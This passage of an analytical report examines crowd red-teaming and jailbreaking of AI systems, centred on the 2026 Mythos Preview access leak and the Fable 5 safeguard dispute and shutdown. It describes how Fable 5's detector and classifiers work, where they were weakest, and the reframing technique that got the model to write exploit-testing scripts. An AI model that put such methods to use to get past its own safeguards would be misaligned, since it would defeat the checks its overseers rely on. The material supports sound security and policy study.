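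The pool of skilled people may also be shrinking. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical knowledge than tricking a chatbot did. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people belong to the platform's Discord channel, but Fredrikson said keeping them interested had taken a lot of work. Gray Swan now offers challenges for beginners and training certificates.

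OpenAI is also trying to depend less on people to attack its models. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) says that current red-teaming methods don't scale, and describes a model trained to attack other models. Such a system can run constantly and doesn't need prize money. But OpenAI still wants human attackers. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company was planning a security exercise with outside researchers.

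### Publicity and independence

The organisers and sponsors have reasons to make these events sound important. The DEF CON organisers announced "more than 165,000 messages" in a press release, but their own data showed 164,208. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls Indirect Prompt Injection Black the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind to date, but the report comes from Reflection AI, one of the challenge's sponsors. Gray Swan sells security products to companies that use AI and recently raised $40 million from investors, according to its *Latest News*. Some of the companies whose models Gray Swan tests also pay for the prizes.

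The results still have value despite these interests. According to the reports on the agent contests, every model failed, and Gray Swan names the models that do worst. A sponsor looking only for good publicity would be unlikely to choose this kind of reporting. However, a company whose model does best can advertise that, and readers may take "hardest to break" to mean safe.

Humane Intelligence's researchers said that public red-teaming could not replace other measures, and Foreign Policy's *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) notes that the DEF CON exercise covered only text.

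The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes the best case for contests. It argues that attackers constantly adapt, so a fixed list of test prompts soon goes out of date, while people competing for prizes keep looking for new attacks. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI also says it will use the contest data to improve its own tests. CAISI was a partner in the contest, but its argument fits the history of DAN.

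### Testing without an invitation

Someone who runs the same experiments without an invitation may be breaking the company's terms of service, as jailbreakers on X now are. The company can close the tester's account, which may end an independent researcher's project, and it might also threaten legal action.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect people who test a system in good faith and in the public interest, as long as they follow established practice for disclosing security faults. A technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts.

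Their most important condition is that the company should not have "sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith. At the time, both Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. This weakens the protection, because a company could withdraw it from anyone who embarrasses it.

A researcher's prompts can look exactly like a criminal's, and anyone whose account is at risk could claim to be doing research. Requiring people to follow disclosure practice would help, because a criminal is unlikely to report the fault, but it would also exclude some well-known jailbreakers. Pliny, for example, publishes jailbreaks openly, often within hours of a model's release, and a company could fairly argue that this gives it no time to fix them.

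In March 2025, Longpre and other researchers published a further proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and for companies to accept reports on a wide range of problems and protect the people who send them. They also wanted a shared system to pass each report to every company it might concern. The contests support this last idea, because attacks on one model often worked on others, and reporting such a flaw to only one company leaves users of the other models exposed.

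By late 2026 companies had expanded their bounties more visibly than they had adopted these protections. OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems such as prompt injection and data theft through agents, with a top payment of $100,000, according to Digital Applied (2026). The programme has a 50% threshold for reproducing a fault, which apparently means an attack must work at least half the time. Ticong reports that in November OpenAI raised its highest reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000. The finder of a single flaw could thus earn about as much as the whole prize pool of the 2025 contest on agents.

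OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty does not cover jailbreaks, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). This is understandable, since forums produce many jailbreaks and many of them unlock nothing dangerous, but it gives people on those forums no financial reason to report a jailbreak to OpenAI before sharing it. A bounty also leaves the problem of sole discretion unsolved, because the company still chooses which kinds of testing to allow.

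## Claude Mythos and Fable 5, April to July 2026

In 2026 Anthropic released its most capable models in stages, with safeguard classifiers and a bug bounty. About 50 vetted organisations got access in April, and the public got a protected version in June. A private chat group still gained access to the restricted model on its first day, and the US government forced the public version offline within four days of its release.

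### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It was a general-purpose model, but its skill with software made it unusually good at finding security flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. An attacker with the same model could have looked for the same flaws.

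Anthropic therefore offered Mythos Preview only through a programme for defenders. *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The purpose was to let them start repairing that software before others had a model this capable.

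By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, roughly quadrupling the programme.

Each new organisation also brought more people who could leak access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that even in the first group, thousands of people probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

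### The Discord group

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the forum was a Discord channel and that the group gained access through a contractor's environment.

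Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* notes that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. This is strong evidence that its members had access. The rest of the story, including the date they gained access, depends largely on one person who asked not to be named.

The members seem to have acted out of curiosity. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* describes the Discord community as following and experimenting with unreleased AI models. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but outsiders cannot check this.

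Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond the contractor's environment. It doesn't seem to have published a fuller finding since. Anthropic could learn from its logs what the group asked the model to do and whether anyone else had got in the same way.

The group cooperated in private for about two weeks before the report appeared, and nothing suggests that anyone issued a public call. The evidence is thin, but the group best fits the scale of coordination as an exchange of methods. It differs from a jailbreaking forum because its members only needed access to the model and did not have to change how it behaved. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release. The model's main protection was therefore the list of approved users, which a single leak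 was enough to bypass.

Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got in, China must have done so already. That worry is reasonable, but it is a guess, because a hobbyist group's success suggests that getting in was easy without showing that anyone else did.

### How Fable 5's safeguards worked

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Everyone got Fable 5 except Glasswing partners, who got Mythos 5 without Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity work.

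Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of both versions, shows how much capability the safeguards had to restrict. In one test, models tried to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic had previously offered to the public.

Fable 5 checks for dangerous cybersecurity work in two steps. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a safeguard classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. If the system blocks a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead and the user sees a notice. A harmless question that looks dangerous therefore usually still gets an answer, but from a weaker model.

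Other classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building rival frontier models. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. These records would also let it search for copies of a shared jailbreak.

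Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly dangerous. A request to look for vulnerabilities in some code is ambiguous, because both attackers and defenders do this. The classifiers also block some requests that are related to security but very likely innocent, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them reaches nothing dangerous.

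According to Anthropic, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of the people affected had probably done nothing wrong. If 1 of 1,000 sessions were malicious and the classifiers flagged 50 of the 1,000, at least 49 of the flagged sessions would be harmless.

### What the testers had found

Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the safeguards. The System Card gives a more cautious account of this testing, because many of the testers attacked a substitute.

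| Tester | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Answers to single questions within hours, and some steps of longer attacks after about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
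| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Anthropic lists several limits of the bounty. About 98% of the attempts were against the substitute. Anthropic estimated that the public bounty represented around 1,000 hours of work, or only 36 seconds per attempt. Participants also couldn't fully automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, as a real attacker might.

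The British institute's result is more informative. Within hours, its testers had a method that worked on single questions, but they were still trying to extend it to complete attacks when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that these interim findings came from a compressed schedule and did not measure how strong Fable 5's safeguards were compared with other models'.

The tests also suggest that the classifiers were weakest against short questions. Another tester, 10a Labs, found that they recognised the pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared. In a separate test of long exploitation tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A single question gives them much less evidence. Even so, one outside partner tried 30 existing public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked.

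Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The release therefore relied on iterative deployment as well as testing beforehand.

### Pliny's claim of 10 June

On 10 June, the day after the release, Pliny the Liberator, founder of the jailbreaking server BASI, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Two days later, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported as fact that a researcher had beaten the model's filters and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. Schneier (2026) likewise wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

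Anthropic disputed the claim. By 12 June it had said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it produced either harmless answers or minor findings that gave no advantage specific to a Mythos model.

Pliny may well have got answers that the safeguards should have blocked, since the British testers had done so within hours. But a screenshot of an attack manual doesn't show how serious the answer was, because an older model or a search engine might provide the same information. It may not even show which model wrote the manual, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block.

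The most useful test would be whether Pliny's method could get the model to complete a long attack, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and using the exploit to move through a network. None of these accounts reports an independent test of this kind. Schneier's wording is fair if it means that someone got past a filter, but that alone doesn't show that the public had gained Mythos 5's abilities.

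The reports attribute the jailbreak to one person, so it is safest to place it at the lowest of the four levels of coordination.

### The order of 12 June

The US government forced Fable 5 offline two days after Pliny's post, but it was reacting to a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that the safeguards should have withheld. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June.

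It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Fortune (2026) describes the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models.

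The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 pm, a little over three days after its release. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

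According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had lost a tool they were using. The order also cut off the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5, which they were supposed to be using to repair critical software.

### The administration's case

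David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, defended the order on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks said the administration would like to lift them once Anthropic had dealt with the problem, Tom's Hardware reported.

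Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. This person said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access.

Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but the outlet could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

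The administration's case does not depend on the jailbreak having been severe. A major technology company had warned officials about a model that its maker considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. Officials could not be sure within a day how bad the problem was, and the company telling them not to worry was selling the model, so a short pause would have been a reasonable request.

The way they made the request is harder to defend. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so if that was the deadline, fixing the model was not a real alternative to withdrawing it. The written order also did not identify the fault. A ban based on nationality is also a poor way to contain a jailbreak, because an American criminal can copy a prompt as easily as a foreign criminal can.

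Some critics doubted that security was the real motive. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, asked whether the order reflected objective security concerns or the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection. The earlier dispute is a reason for suspicion, but officials had also received a real report.

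### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said that if such a finding justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

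Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this decision had not come through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

Anthropic's later account, Redeploying Fable 5, says that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the statement of 12 June had not mentioned. But it also reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same problems. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

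This comparison is the best evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, the jailbreak had not given users access to the capabilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the result, but its claim was specific enough that Amazon or the government could have checked it with the report and ordinary access to the other models.

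### Katie Moussouris's view

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also read the Amazon report. She helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

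By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they asked for repairs instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and confirm that the repair works. A script that tests a repair may have to trigger the original flaw, so an attacker can use the same script. She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and that attackers would use other models instead, including foreign ones not covered by US export controls.

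She had also dealt with a similar mistake before. In 2013 an international agreement on export controls added "intrusion software" to its list in language so broad that it covered routine work such as reporting vulnerabilities. She was in the expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the report privately, so it may have expected a sympathetic reader. However, her description closely matches the company's, and she put her considerable reputation behind it. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the order, but Moussouris says they had not read the report. Their letter is good evidence of what defenders want from such models, but much weaker evidence of what Amazon found.

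Anthropic and Moussouris have the better case on how serious the jailbreak was. The charge that Anthropic was overconfident is harder to dismiss, because it released the model while the British institute was still making progress against the model's safeguards, and then asked the government to trust its own judgement that a new finding was minor.

### The return and the new classifier

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after more than 18 days offline.

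Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier against the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported this figure. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

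The 99% applies to one technique. It says nothing about how the classifier would perform against a different method, or a version that a forum had reworded many times. Even for the same technique, repetition matters. If each attempt had a 1% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. An account that set off the classifier 99 times would be easy to notice, but a hundred people making one attempt each would be harder to spot, which is one reason to keep records of traffic across accounts.

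The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. By Anthropic's figures, the company did block the technique, so her first prediction was wrong, but she was right that the attempt would weaken the model for defence. In July she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stopped defenders from finding bugs.

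Anthropic has not published how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so outsiders can't properly judge whether its benefit justifies the extra blocking. The benefit seems small. If all the models Anthropic tested could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, an attacker blocked on Fable 5 has plenty of alternatives. The classifier's main effect was probably to satisfy the government and bring the model back.

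Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, building on an executive order of 2 June. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public in September, its counterpart, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

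### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute in June was partly about the meaning of "jailbreak". Amazon's researchers, and probably Pliny, had found one in the sense that they got past a safeguard. But people use the word both for a trick that produces one harmless answer and for a method that removes every restriction, so a government official who hears that someone has jailbroken a dangerous model can't tell which of these they found.

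Anthropic therefore began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The version it published on 30 June has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
- **Breadth** is the number of different attacks that the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
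- **Discoverability** is how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

That version did not assign points, so this example uses an assumed scale of 0 to 3 for each criterion. A specialist finds a way to make a model write working exploits for one common type of flaw in web servers. Weaker models can't do this reliably. The technique takes a day of skilled prompting for each exploit, and the specialist has told nobody. Later the specialist shares it on a Discord server, where members simplify it until it works on the second try. Someone then posts it on a public forum.

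| Criterion | Known only to the specialist | Simplified and posted |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 0 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 4 | 10 |

The model's abilities are the same in both columns. The total more than doubles only because the community has made those abilities easier to use and available to more people, so a developer can't score a jailbreak just once. The members of the 2023 Discord group who asked one another to keep their prompts off public sites were keeping discoverability low, though for their own benefit.

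Adding up the points has a serious fault, because it can rank a jailbreak highly even when it gives an attacker nothing new. A well-known prompt that makes a model repeat information any search engine provides might score 0 for capability gain and 1 for breadth, but 3 on each of the other two criteria. Its total of 7 would put it above the specialist's private method. A better rule would use capability gain to cap the severity rating, so that a jailbreak with no gain could never rank as severe.

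The Amazon technique would have scored low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right, and fairly low on ease of weaponisation if Moussouris's description is accurate. But the scale alone would not have ended the argument, because someone still has to assign the scores. In June, Anthropic would have given a low score, while officials who suspected that Chinese attackers were already using the technique might have given a high one. To agree, both would have had to test the same prompts on the same weaker models, which took about two weeks in practice.

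### Reporting a jailbreak in private

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in the model and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that someone was using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

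At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. On 24 July, Pliny claimed to have found a universal jailbreak but withheld it for private disclosure. This was more responsible than Pliny's usual practice of publishing openly.

Withholding the method also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. Anthropic could settle the matter without publishing the prompt by saying whether it had received the jailbreak, how many kinds of task the jailbreak unblocked, and whether it had fixed the fault.

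Ten days after Pliny's claim, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argued that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. They wrote that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. They proposed borrowing the norms of software security, where someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and commonly gives the maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing.

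In December 2026, someone complained that a jailbreak reported to Anthropic in July still worked. The month matches Pliny's claim, but that alone doesn't show it was the same jailbreak. A 90-day deadline from the July report would have expired by the end of October.

If the complaint is accurate, Anthropic may still have had a good reason. A software company can usually fix a flaw without making the product worse, but blocking one more jailbreak with a classifier may also block more harmless requests. Anthropic might reasonably leave a minor jailbreak unfixed, as Moussouris thought it should have done with the Amazon technique. But it would then need to tell the person who reported it, because someone who keeps a jailbreak private and hears nothing has little reason to keep the next one private.

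The proposed scale could make this worse. A jailbreak that its finder keeps secret scores low on discoverability, so the developer may treat it as less urgent. Publishing it would raise the score and probably lead to a faster fix. Developers could avoid rewarding publication by scoring each private report as if the method were already public. Under that scoring, it would be very hard for a developer to justify a universal jailbreak still working after five months.

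## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Tay and Fable 5 both went offline within days of release. Microsoft withdrew Tay because anyone on Twitter could see what it was writing, while the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a weakness that was not known to have harmed anyone.

Times in the table run from the system's release or, if the system was already public, from the change or post that began the episode. "First failure" means the first one that became publicly known.

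| Case | Point of attack | Coordination | Likely motive | Who was harmed | First failure | Owner's response | What the owner changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Prompting; learning unproven | Explicit call, then imitation | Amusement, provocation | People and groups it insulted | Within hours | 16 hours | Withdrew it; its successor avoided whole subjects |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Prompting | Exchange of methods | Sexual amusement | Minorities; people whose messages it reused | 7 days | 16 days (statement), 19 days (withdrawal) | New version wrote its own replies and penalised abusive users |
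| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Prompting | None known | Testing | Groups it maligned | Within days | 10 months (new version) | Trained on paid reviewers' ratings |
| DAN, 2022–23 | Prompting | Exchange of methods | Curiosity, fun, information | No known victim | About a month | Nearly a year for most prompts | Apparently added a safeguard |
| ElevenLabs, 2023 | Prompting | Exchange of methods | Amusement, provocation | Celebrities it imitated | Under a month | 1 day after the clips | Limited cloning to paying users |
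| Glorbo, 2023 | Reading | Explicit call | Protest, fun | Nobody seriously | Soon after the post | Soon after the mockery | Deleted the article |
| Bing Image Creator, 2023 | Prompting | Explicit call | Propaganda "for fun" | Jews and other minorities | 2 days | Unclear | Promised more guardrails |
| Taylor Swift images, 2024 | Prompting | Explicit call, then imitation | Sexual challenge | Swift and other women | Unknown | Over 2 weeks | Microsoft tightened Designer |
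| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Prompting | Invited | Prizes, curiosity | Nobody | Over 5 days | About a year (new version) | Redesigned the classifiers |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Prompting and reading | Imitation at most | Provocation | Jews | Under a day | Same evening | Removed old instructions; added a check before posting |
| Grok's undressing of people, 2025–26 | Prompting | Mostly imitation | Sexual interest, humiliation | Women and children in photographs | Within days | About 2 weeks | Limited public requests to subscribers, then blocked such edits |
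| Hot-dog test, 2026 | Reading | One person | Journalism | Nobody | Within 24 hours | After press coverage | Corrected one answer |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Access | Private exchange of methods | Curiosity | No known victim | Same day | 2 weeks (investigation) | Not disclosed |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Prompting | One person; separately, Amazon's researchers | Demonstration, testing | Users who lost access | 1 day (disputed) | 3 days, on government orders | Added a classifier |

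Fable 5's row is the most debatable. Willison put the word "jailbreak" in quotation marks when he wrote about the finding that led to the order.

### Patterns and exceptions

Better-organised crowds did not reliably do more harm. The Glorbo players had an explicit call and a clear plan, but they produced only a silly article. Most people who asked Grok to undress women had no plan, and Grok made millions of sexualised images. The harm depended more on how easily a newcomer could copy the request and whether the result affected someone who had not asked for it. The Taylor Swift images are a partial exception because an organised group made them, though people outside the group spread them to most of their audience.

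Prompting explains most of the cases in the table. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a crowd changed a system by teaching it, which is what people usually remember Tay for. The clearest example of such teaching is still the small 2014 game *Bot or Not?*. There may be no clear later examples because developers didn't let their chatbots learn directly from strangers, so the lack of examples doesn't show that this precaution was unnecessary.

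Owners usually reacted fastest when the offensive material appeared in public under their own product's name, as with Tay and Grok's praise of Hitler. xAI took much longer to respond to pictures that undressed women, although these were also public and did more damage to the people in them. OpenAI was slower still to respond to DAN, which people used in private sessions. ElevenLabs was an exception, responding within a day to clips that mainly hurt people outside the company.

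Nearly all of these systems failed within about a month, but a system that nobody managed to exploit would not appear in the table. The Angus Steakhouse and Poison Fountain campaigns had no known effect, and there may be many more failed attempts that reporters never heard of.

### Why people take part

The fullest study of participants is *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025). The researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, in December 2022 and January 2023, when DAN first circulated. They approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked each one to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. The video interviews lasted just under an hour on average, and the researchers asked participants to demonstrate an attack.

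Most participants did it for fun, and many out of curiosity. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error that had begun with an idle question. Many were also worried about the technology and wanted to show that its makers did not have it under control. Some did it because they worked in security or hoped to, or because a good screenshot brings attention; one participant's joke reached about 100,000 people.

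These people rarely belonged to a formal team, but they constantly borrowed one another's methods. One compared it to improvised comedy, with perhaps a dozen people on Twitter reworking the same idea. Few of those involved would have called it a coordinated attack.

One participant thought it hardly mattered if a chatbot was rude to the person who had provoked it in private. The participant saw a problem when people could make a bot insult others, because they were then using the bot to troll. This distinction separates DAN's users from the people who got Tay to insult Zoë Quinn, though both groups may have been having fun.

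Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but their method made any other finding very unlikely. They recruited people who shared their attacks openly, relied on participants' accounts of their own intentions, and made the absence of malice part of their definition. They also call the activity red-teaming, although most participants worked in their own time and not at the request of a system's owner. Of the twelve people they approached who were not men, only four agreed to take part. The study is good evidence of which motives exist, but not of how common each one is.

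For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and analysed survey answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. About 28% said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Curiosity about chatbots' limits, entertainment and wanting particular information were about equally common reasons, and many people gave more than one. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried.

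The survey counted any attempt to get past a refusal, successful or not. One respondent tried because they knew the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. So not all of the 28% are jailbreakers like Pliny, but forums evidently draw on a very common impulse.

Research on trolling describes less friendly motives. *A functionalist approach to online trolling* notes that trolling is most commonly associated with sadism and psychopathy. *Why Do People Sometimes Wear an Anonymous Mask?* adds that anonymity doesn't only make people behave worse; people who enjoy antagonising others also deliberately choose anonymous places. In interviews that *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* summarises, self-confessed gaming trolls said they trolled for enjoyment, revenge and thrills, and named boredom as one trigger.

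This work rests largely on self-reports, and none of it sampled the users who attacked Tay or Bing Image Creator. It does fit research on 4chan. Mariconti and colleagues describe raiders who post a hateful comment on YouTube and then return to /pol/ to brag about it. For them the audience is part of the reward, which would help explain why bots that post in public attract so much of this behaviour.

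More recently, money has become a motive too. Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across online platforms, found jailbreakers mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram. In IT Brew's article *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Open Measures researcher Ryan Aliapoulios said that a "niche community interest" had become an ecosystem with its own division of labour. The sellers behind Kriminal.ai and Storm-2139 fit that description. But Open Measures searches for threats, so it will mostly find people who look like threats. Inie and colleagues' sample was similarly skewed towards people who were happy to talk.

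### Why a crowd finds what testers miss

Whatever their motives, the members of a crowd can put in far more hours than a company's testers. Suppose that a fault takes T = 100,000 hours of attack to find on average. If people search independently and at a constant rate, the chance of finding it within t hours is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

A company that tests for 3,000 hours has a 3% chance of finding the fault. If the public then spends 100,000 hours a day on the system, the chance that someone finds it on the first day is 63%.

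Fixing the faults the testers find doesn't help much. If the system has 100 such faults, the testers will find about three. Even if the company fixes all three, the public will find about 61 of the other 97 on the first day.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, set out the theory behind this kind of calculation in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Testers find the easy faults first, so progress slows. After long testing, the chance that the next use of the system causes a failure is roughly K/t, where t is the testing done so far and K depends on the system's original quality. Halving the failure rate therefore requires doubling the total amount of testing.

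Anderson also considers outsiders who are less efficient because they can't see how the product works inside. In the example, if an hour of the public's time were worth only a hundredth of a tester's hour, 100,000 hours a day would still equal 1,000 tester hours, enough to match the 3,000-hour test in three days.

Outsiders may also try harder. Anderson argues that paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. In the early 1990s, when Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption.

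The formula stops working once people share methods. After one person posts a working jailbreak, the next person can find it in minutes instead of 100,000 hours. Even a partial success can speed up the search by showing others where to look. Anderson describes security processors for cash machines that few outsiders had examined in about 20 years. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and many more attacks soon followed.

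Sharing can also waste effort. If the public spends 90% of its hours pasting prompts the system already blocks, only 10,000 useful hours remain, and the chance of finding a new fault on the first day falls to about 10%.

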